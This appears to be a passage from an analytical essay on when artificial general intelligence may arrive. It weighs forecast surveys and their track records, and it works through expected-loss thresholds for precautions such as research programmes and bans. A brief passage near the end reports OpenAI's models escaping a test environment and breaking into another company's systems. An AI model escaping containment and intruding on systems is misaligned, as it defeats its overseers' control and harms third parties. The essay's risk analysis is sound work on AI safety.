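| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | about 40% by 2047 |
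| AI Impacts, researchers, December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, the same survey | people could automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The figures from the spring panel allow for AGI never arriving.)

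### How much depends on the wording

The two answers from AI Impacts' survey, one about every task and one about every occupation, are 56 years apart, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing every job. The survey's designers don't know why the gap is so large. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart describe a gap in the 2023 round too, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. Perhaps people think of software when asked about "every task" and of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation." Whatever the reason, the researchers surveyed don't seem to have a settled view of the date.

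Some of the spread comes from real differences in how AGI is defined. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers online and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 43.7 per cent expected it within five years, and 3.9 per cent thought nobody could build it. Yet 52.4 per cent said it needed a fundamental breakthrough. A poll this small is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it shows that many respondents who thought a breakthrough was needed did not conclude that AGI was far off.

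Economists gave a much lower probability to a much harder milestone in a 2026 survey described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. They saw a 14 per cent chance of "rapid progress" by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts with the independence of a chief executive. AGI could arrive without meeting that description, so the 14 per cent is not a forecast of AGI.

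Even the format of the answer can greatly change a survey's results. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a survey in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. The median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the question asked for odds of one in some number and listed the odds of other events as examples. That question was about extinction rather than dates, but the gap is a good reason not to treat any single survey figure as a measurement.

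The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the survey answers. In AI Impacts' surveys, each researcher gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a full distribution to each person's answers, then combine the distributions. Suppose one researcher is sure AGI will come around 2030 and another is sure it will come around 2090. Averaging their dates gives 2060, which both consider very unlikely, while averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance that AGI comes around 2030, which matters to someone deciding what to do this year.

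Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report regularly grades its own predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee points out that nobody will be able to grade the AGI prediction, because it doesn't specify what would count as AGI.

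### The record of technology forecasts

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. About ten weeks before that, *The New York Times* had suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago.

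Predictions about artificial intelligence have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by being too early. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Bhabha's promise of fusion power within two decades was also too early.

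People retell these stories because the forecasts were so wrong, which means we can't use them to estimate how often experts err or in which direction. They do show that people working closely on a technology, as Wright and Simon were, can badly misjudge when it will arrive. Wright overestimated the wait by a factor of more than twenty, and the wait Simon expected to last twenty years has already lasted sixty-one. Someone whose best guess is thirty years should take both ten and ninety seriously, rather than allowing for five years either way.

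Forecasts recorded in advance and later scored are better evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared recent predictions with eighteen months of results and found that most had been too slow, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026.

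In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent, and the least optimistic quarter at 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Spread evenly over fifteen years, those figures imply yearly chances of about 10 and 2 per cent. It happened within roughly a year, so even the optimists should have been surprised.

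Some recent forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75 per cent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The loudest predictions are likely to be the boldest, so they aren't a fair sample of what informed people expected.

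The forecasters with the best short-term records don't agree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict the next benchmark score and still be badly wrong about what it means. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mostly about what the scores mean.

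### The case for broad timelines, and the reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that we should stop choosing between early and late dates. His first reason is that very well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the others see things more clearly. When Ord wrote, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, while Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

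Ord's second reason is that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of early dates, then thought 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. Summarising this as "four years" implies a precision that Kokotajlo never claimed. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 10th to 90th percentile range is 3 to 100 years.

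The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks when people are answering different questions, as they often are, or when some of them have newer evidence. One group that Ord uses as an example now says it has such evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues changed their forecasts after METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. They attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself and expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without any AI.

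They support the date with several calculations. One extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, and reaches a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Another extends Anthropic's record of how much of its research has been automated by AI and gives late 2027. A third extends what staff report about their productivity and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, and a somewhat later date when the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

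Most of these calculations start from data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the estimate for Anthropic is wrong, several of these dates will be wrong too.

The group's surprise is also a reason to widen the range. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the acceleration the group now infers for November had less than a 4 per cent chance. The model may have been centred on the wrong date, but its range may also have been too narrow. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and could not reach strong conclusions.

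Their dates had already moved in both directions. According to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese commentary, the model they published in December 2025 put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than before. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. One reason was that a new AI model had impressed him, so he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. At the four-month doubling time he was assuming, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but if they know their dates often move by a year or more, they should not give a range much narrower than that.

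thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considered the same evidence and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little under one half. That seems the better reading. The November findings justify moving a good deal of probability into the next two or three years. They do much less to rule out a long delay, since an AI that automates research at Anthropic might still not learn on the job or run a shop. Lifland and colleagues' own 35 to 65 per cent for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 leaves about as much probability for every later date.

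### Combining the possibilities

Someone who can't choose between these views can give each of them a share. Suppose current methods are enough, or one idea is missing, or AGI is far off or will never come. Let the chance of AGI within five years be 80 per cent in the first case, 20 per cent in the second and zero in the third. (All these figures are invented.) With equal credence in the three,

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0 \approx 0.33$$

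and with credences of 10, 40 and 50 per cent the answer falls to

$$0.1\times 0.8 + 0.4\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0 = 0.16$$

A person with the second set of credences is a sceptic who puts the chance that current methods fall short at nine in ten. Yet half of their 16 per cent comes from the remaining one-in-ten chance that current methods are enough. Arguments that current methods are missing something have to be very strong to justify ignoring the chance of artificial general intelligence in the next five years.

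The second set of credences is also what the first person should hold after five years without AGI. The probability of that outcome was 0.2 if current methods were enough, 0.8 if one idea was missing and 1 if AGI was far off. The first person gave these three possibilities equal credence, so dividing each figure by their total of 2 gives the new credences: 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Five years without AGI should therefore lower this person's estimate of the chance of AGI in the next five from 33 to 16 per cent.

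Passing years would teach nothing to someone who was certain that the chance was the same every year. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of AGI within ten years is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

and the average wait is $1/0.05 = 20$ years. If AGI still hasn't come in 2046, the average wait from then will again be 20 years. People joke that AGI is always twenty years away, as if this proved the forecasters foolish, but under a constant chance they would have been right every time.

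Nobody is certain of the yearly chance of AGI arriving, however, and a long enough run of years without it is evidence that the chance was lower than assumed. If the chance had been 5 per cent ever since Simon's prediction in 1965, the probability of getting to 2026 without AGI would have been $0.95^{61}$, or about 4 per cent. That is strong evidence against a 5 per cent chance for the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the chance now, because Simon's computers were far too slow to train anything like a modern network.

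### Why early and late do not cancel

A natural response to a broad distribution is that AGI may come sooner than expected but may equally come later, so the uncertainty makes no difference. To see what is wrong with this, take someone whose median is thirty years. Because forecasting errors tend to be proportional, a reasonable choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The chance of arrival within $t$ years is

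$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/30)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, and $\sigma$ measures the spread. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 18 and 49 years. With $\sigma = 1$, it lies between 11 and 82. To keep the example simple, there is no share for never.

| | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
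|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 10 years | 1.4% | 13.6% |
| Arrival in 10 to 90 years | 97.2% | 72.8% |
| Arrival after more than 90 years | 1.4% | 13.6% |

Doubling the spread doesn't move the median, but it adds 12.2 percentage points both to the chance that AGI arrives within ten years and to the chance that it takes more than ninety. If learning to keep an AGI under control takes ten years, the chance that AGI comes before anyone is ready rises almost tenfold, from 1.4 to 13.6 per cent. The extra chance of a long wait doesn't offset this, because people who need ten years gain little safety from having a hundred instead of thirty. A later arrival does make early work more likely to be wasted or out of date. That is a drawback of preparing, but a different kind of loss from being caught unprepared.

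Ord's forecast shows the same effect with real figures. When he wrote, his median was 12 years away, and he gave about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. The early half of his distribution is close to a lognormal with $\sigma$ of about 1.1, which gives a 21 per cent chance within five years. With the same median but a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the chance would be only 4 per cent.

Greater uncertainty can also make an early arrival less likely. If the median is five years rather than thirty, the chance of AGI within ten years is 92 per cent with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 76 per cent with $\sigma = 1$. The wider spread lowers the chance because the median already falls within the decade. Doubt about their own forecasts therefore gives most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose medians are decades away, reason to take the next ten years more seriously, but it gives Lifland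 and colleagues reason to be somewhat less alarmed.

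## How likely a danger must be before it calls for action

What to do about AGI depends on more than its probability. A town with a 1 per cent chance of a flood this year should probably clear its drains, but it shouldn't relocate.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a danger has probability $p$ and would cause a loss $L$, and a precaution that costs $C$ removes a share $r$ of that loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $pL$. With the precaution, people pay $C$ for certain and still face an expected loss of $p(1-r)L$. The precaution is worth taking when

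$$C + p(1-r)L < pL$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost. Take a loss of 1,000,000 and a precaution that removes 1 per cent of it. If the precaution costs 100, the threshold is

$$\frac{100}{0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = 1\%$$

If the protection costs 10,000, the threshold is 100 per cent, so buying it would break even only if the danger were certain. Whether an uncertain danger justifies a measure therefore depends partly on the measure's price. Someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent should buy the protection at the lower price but not at 10,000.

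The formula also works if the precaution makes the loss less likely instead of smaller. $C$ and $L$ have to be in the same units, so anyone comparing money with lives has to put a price on a life. The table counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, at $1 million each, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. The costs of the precautions and the shares of the loss they remove are invented.

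| Precaution | Cost | Share of the danger removed | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Compulsory tests before release | $100 billion | 5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| A ban that most countries obey | $50 trillion | 20% | about 3% |
| A ban that rival countries ignore | $50 trillion | 1% | about 63% |

Whether a ban would work can matter as much as how likely the danger is. The two bans cost the same, but the danger must be twenty times as likely to justify the one that rivals ignore.

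A precaution may also have side effects. If research on controlling AGI makes weaker systems safer too, that benefit should be subtracted from the research's cost. Other precautions might increase the danger, which makes $r$ negative, and then no probability is high enough to justify them. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) describes how a ban could do this. In his scenario, an accident frightens people into trying to stop AI research, and the research loses its funding. Someone builds a very powerful system anyway, mostly by having AI improve itself, and by then the methods for controlling such systems are out of date. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks accidents discouraged the research that would have produced safer reactors.

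### Arrival and harm

The probability of great harm from AGI is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it does great harm if it arrives. With 20 per cent for arrival, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied for 2039, and 5 per cent for harm, the result is

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

or 1 per cent. On the table's figures, that justifies the research and the tests but neither of the bans.

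Feasibility is therefore only one factor in the decision. Someone who gives AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of doing great harm if it does, puts the overall chance of great harm at 0.09 per cent. For a sceptic who gives arrival 5 per cent and harm 40 per cent, the overall chance is 2 per cent, so the sceptic has about 22 times as much reason to take precautions as the first person.

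On these figures, the long dispute about when artificial general intelligence will arrive has little bearing on whether to fund research, but it could decide whether to support a ban. If the true chance of arrival were 2 per cent instead of 20, the danger would fall to 0.1 per cent, still 80 times the threshold for the research programme. If arrival were certain, the danger would rise to 5 per cent, enough to justify the ban that most countries obey.

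### A low bar for large dangers

The philosopher Huw Price used to direct a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In the formula, this means the threshold falls as $L$ rises. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

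Price points out that we already accept unequal burdens of proof. An emergency department treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks that with AI, the heavier burden belongs on whoever wants to dismiss the danger.

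His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for 1 catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers were much closer, since two shuttles were lost in 135 flights.

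The *Challenger* decision was easier than most decisions about AI, as Price partly acknowledges. The engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed an AGI. Waiting for warmer weather would have delayed the launch by a few days and removed nearly all of that particular danger, so $C$ was small and $r$ was close to 1. For a delay to AGI, $C$ could be far larger, and nobody knows how much danger the delay would remove.

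Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The number doesn't follow from his principle. A 1-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths, while the same chance of killing 150 passengers means 0.000015. Treating every life equally would lower the limit to about 2 in a quadrillion. Nobody could show that an AI system met either limit, so we could use them only to forbid AGI altogether. Price's case for taking the danger seriously is much better than his proposed standard for accepting it, because taking a danger seriously can take little effort.

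Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion about the burden of proof in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend. Given that and the stakes, he says, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks most of the reassuring arguments are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning behind them.

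The evidence a sceptic needs depends on which policy the sceptic opposes. An argument against the research programme in the table has to show that the danger is below 1 in 80,000, which would take something close to a proof. An argument against the ban that most countries obey only has to show that the danger is below about 3 per cent, and ordinary good reasons might be enough. Bengio's demand is reasonable for deciding whether to study the danger, but it is too strong if a government uses it to justify any restriction whose supporters can describe a catastrophe.

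The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers an argument that requires even less agreement. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AGI would not have to be that capable. The argument is as follows.

1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that they do so within five years.
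2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is gradual, people could slowly lose control of their own future.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind.
5. So AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

Chappell doesn't specify which measures to take. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it also lets someone agree with every step of the argument and support only a small research budget.

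The 1 per cent in this argument is also a probability of arrival, not of disaster. Chappell says that even a 1 per cent chance of a technology we can't be confident of surviving is a credible risk, but people differ widely on how likely survival must be before they feel confident of it. If the chance of surviving the technology is 90 per cent, the overall chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If it is 99.9 per cent, which some people would still hesitate to call safe when everyone's life is at stake, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000, just below the threshold for the research programme. Chappell could resolve this ambiguity by giving a number for premise 2.

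A reader who replied to Chappell rejected the 1 per cent figure, arguing that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given decade and that language models aren't progress towards it. Chappell answered that this decade isn't typical, because progress has been extraordinary and a fair number of experts take superintelligence seriously. The reader then gave the example of Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea, who had good reason in the 1840s to be excited about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer, although the first general-purpose electronic computer was still a century away. But as Chappell pointed out, Lovelace could have thought rapid progress unusually likely in her time and still have been 99 per cent sure that some obstacle would stop it, which leaves the 1 per cent chance that Chappell's argument requires.

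The same reader's better objection was that nobody can research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and that companies and universities already spend heavily on trying. Both points are about $r$. If research can't reduce the danger, $r$ is zero and no probability justifies the research. If others have already paid for the most useful work, the next billion dollars will remove less of the danger than the last. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment, but his argument needs an answer to these objections because it concludes that we should take measures, not just be concerned.

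### Whether deep uncertainty is reassuring

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks our deep ignorance is a reason not to worry. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. The press helped make modern science possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks AI is a change on this scale, and that we should respond to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism" and consider every specific scenario pretty unlikely.

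He also thinks clever people talk themselves into pessimism because destroying things is easier than creating them. A story about destruction is short and easy to tell, while a story in which society holds together needs thousands of details that nobody can supply in advance. So the longer people argue about an unknown future, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the danger is real.

Critics ask whether Cowen would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was going to end anyway, so the choice is between uncertain futures, and AI at least offers great benefits, including help with other dangers.

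Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies to Cowen's essay. ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog.) The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The situation would be highly uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. He then considers three candidates for a better argument in Cowen's essay.

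One argument is that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume that this one won't. Alexander responds that we could equally well compare AI with a new and more intelligent species. He counts about a dozen such cases in human evolution, and says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. That record is doubtful, since some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones. But it still supports his point that past cases lead to different conclusions depending on which ones we choose.

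Another way to estimate the chance of extinction is to count it as one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, which makes it about 1 per cent. Alexander responds by listing things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts to their religion, or a new home on Venus. By this method, thinking of a hundred harmless motives would put the chance that the starship kills us at about 1 per cent, and thinking of a hundred more would halve it. The scenarios aren't equally likely or equally specific, so counting them is no guide to how likely extinction is.

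The remaining view is that an unproven danger has zero probability. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

thezvi, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, disputes the idea that doom is one distant possibility among many. Once intelligences more capable than ours are making the important choices, thezvi thinks, most outcomes are very bad for people, and this holds even if many details of the usual stories are wrong. If so, Cowen's point about specific scenarios loses its force, because the danger is the sum of a great many of them. Each way a ship might sink can be unlikely although ships in general sink fairly often. But the claim that most outcomes are bad is itself a prediction about a world nobody has seen, so it needs more support than the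 unpredictability of that world can give it.

Alexander's charge fits some of Cowen's sentences but not his whole position. Cowen expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and he thinks refusing AI would be dangerous too. He doesn't argue that ignorance makes AI safe. He supports research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has helped fund some of it, but he opposes slowing AI down. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) sums up a conversation in which he says that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and give power to the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

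Supporting measures that impose small burdens and rejecting those that impose large ones is consistent with the threshold formula if the danger is moderately likely. Cowen's disagreement with Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent, may therefore be less about how to reason under uncertainty than about how likely the danger is and how much freedom is worth. Lost freedom belongs in $C$, but a risk doesn't have to be close to certain to justify that loss, and Cowen never says how likely the danger would have to be before he changed his mind.

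### Does total uncertainty mean 50 per cent?

Alexander's own rule is that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question containing two invented words.

The rule is open to his own objection about counting scenarios. Suppose we are totally uncertain about how the starship's visit will end. The rule gives 50 per cent to the ending in which the aliens kill everyone, 50 per cent to the one in which they buy some uranium and leave in peace, and 50 per cent to the one in which they ignore us and settle on Venus. Only one of these endings can happen, but their probabilities add up to 150 per cent. Giving 50 per cent each to "they kill us" and "they don't" treats two scenarios as equally likely, which is the same mistake as treating a hundred scenarios as equally likely.

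Alexander could reply that we aren't totally uncertain about the aliens, since we know that these endings exclude one another. That would save the rule, but the rule then wouldn't apply to AI either, because we know much more about AI than about bloxors. He doesn't seem to have used the rule to reach his own estimate of 33 per cent, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot.

Grossi uses a model from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) to show how much the choice of scenarios matters. Their *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years.

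- Scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us (alignment).
- Some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them (oversight).

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. Destruction here includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices. Its probability is the product of each protection's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each protection has a 90 per cent chance of working, the probability of destruction is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. People who know nothing might give each protection a 50 per cent chance, but their answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities, as the table shows.

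| What gets a probability of 50 per cent | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| The single statement "AI will destroy humanity" | 50% |
| Each of the four protections | 6.25% |
| The same, but half of all oversight relies on aligned AI | 9.4% |
| The same, but a third of oversight relies on aligned AI and a third on a ban | 10.4% |
| The four protections and four more that nobody has thought of yet | 0.39% |

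Grossi calculated all of these except the first. The third row is higher than the second because people will probably use AI to watch over AI. If alignment has failed, that kind of oversight fails with it, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50 to 25 per cent. (Grossi calls the resulting rise in the danger roughly 33 per cent, but from 6.25 to 9.4 it is 50 per cent.)

The highest figure in the table is 128 times the lowest, and very little of the difference comes from knowledge about AI. Total uncertainty therefore doesn't support Alexander's 50 per cent, or a small number like the one he attributes to Cowen. A usable probability has to come from evidence, such as how well today's methods of controlling AI work and whether they keep working as systems improve.

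Cappelen and colleagues think their model puts the burden of proof on people who are confident of survival, because they now have to say which protection will work. This is useful, since confidence in survival is also a prediction that needs support. But the answer depends on which protections are listed. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list might leave out some ways to survive, such as friendly AI systems holding hostile ones in check. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, though they doubt that it is far too high. They compare it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, which rarely omits the real one. But we know those reasons from experience of many parties, and we have no such experience of the arrival of AGI.

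### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If $L$ can be as large as anyone likes, the threshold $C/(rL)$ can be as close to zero as anyone likes, and a far-fetched story can then justify almost any sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very influential writer on the dangers of AI, called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You don't believe him. But if he claims $10^{30}$ victims, and you value each life at $1 million, the threshold for paying is

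$$\frac{5}{10^{30} \times 10^{6}} = 5 \times 10^{-36}$$

and it is hard to be that sure he is lying. If you are, he can name a larger number. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

Critics say worrying about AGI is the same mistake. Bengio replies that the probabilities aren't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of human extinction. He adds that we don't have to treat the loss as infinite, since many finite harms on the way to AGI would be bad enough.

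The survey figure of 5 per cent is weaker support than it looks, because people can give far lower figures when they answer in odds instead of percentages, as the survey on extinction by 2100 showed. A similar drop would reduce it to about 1 in 15 million, too low to justify even the research programme in the earlier table.

Bengio's other point is more useful. The research programme's threshold is 1 in 80,000 counting only people now alive, so its defenders don't need to assume an astronomical loss. Some writers also count people who might live in the far future if humanity survives. With $10^{30}$ of them, even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance would justify enormous sacrifices, and the defenders would be in the same position as the stranger's victim. They can avoid this by leaving those people out of the calculation, even if they care about them.

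The evidence also differs. The only evidence for the stranger's claim is his word, and he can raise the number of victims whenever he needs to. The evidence about AI doesn't depend on how large a loss anyone claims. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and people can study how and why.

A commenter on Chappell's essay raises a version of an old objection to Pascal's wager, that it works equally well for other gods. Over a billion people believe in Hinduism, the commenter says, including far more professors than expect AGI soon, and the stakes would be very high if it were true. The commenter asks whether everyone should therefore give it more than a 1 per cent chance and act accordingly. Another commenter answers that AGI doesn't require anything supernatural or contrary to known physics. That is a good reason to treat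 the two differently, but it shows only that AGI is possible in principle, not that it is near.

Even if the danger is fairly likely, a precaution may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. If the danger is 1 per cent and the research programme removes 1 per cent of it, the whole billion dollars has a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor who gives $100 of it has a chance of about 1 in 100 billion. We accept very small chances elsewhere, though this one might seem close to a mugging again. On a short drive, a seat belt has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving your life, and few people consider it foolish to wear one. It seems more sensible to judge the programme as a whole than donation by donation, as we would a vaccination campaign.

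### Estimates too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, object to using such probabilities at all. They think that attaching a number to speculation makes it look like measurement. They concede that concrete evidence of a threat to human existence might come too late to act on, but they argue that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort on the possibility of an alien invasion.

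Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can work out an asteroid's path from physics. People who estimate the danger from AGI have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory. Bengio accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of this danger. He would trust surveys of experts to some extent, as we trust the combined long-term predictions of economists, but he says they aren't enough on their own to drive policy.

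A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities lets us track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions that will be settled soon. But forecasters with equally good short-term records disagree widely about AGI, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

A government that declines to give a probability still has to decide whether to pay for the research programme. If it refuses, it acts as if the danger were below 1 in 80,000, or as if the research would achieve less than its supporters think. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support the claim that restrictions would increase the danger.

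It helps to begin with the threshold, because to decide about a precaution we only need to know whether the probability of the danger is above or below it. Suppose someone can't choose between 0.1 and 10 per cent and gives them equal credence. Both are far above 1 in 80,000, so the uncertainty makes no difference to the research programme. It matters a great deal for the ban with the 3 per cent threshold, which would be well justified if the probability is 10 per cent but far from justified if it is 0.1 per cent.

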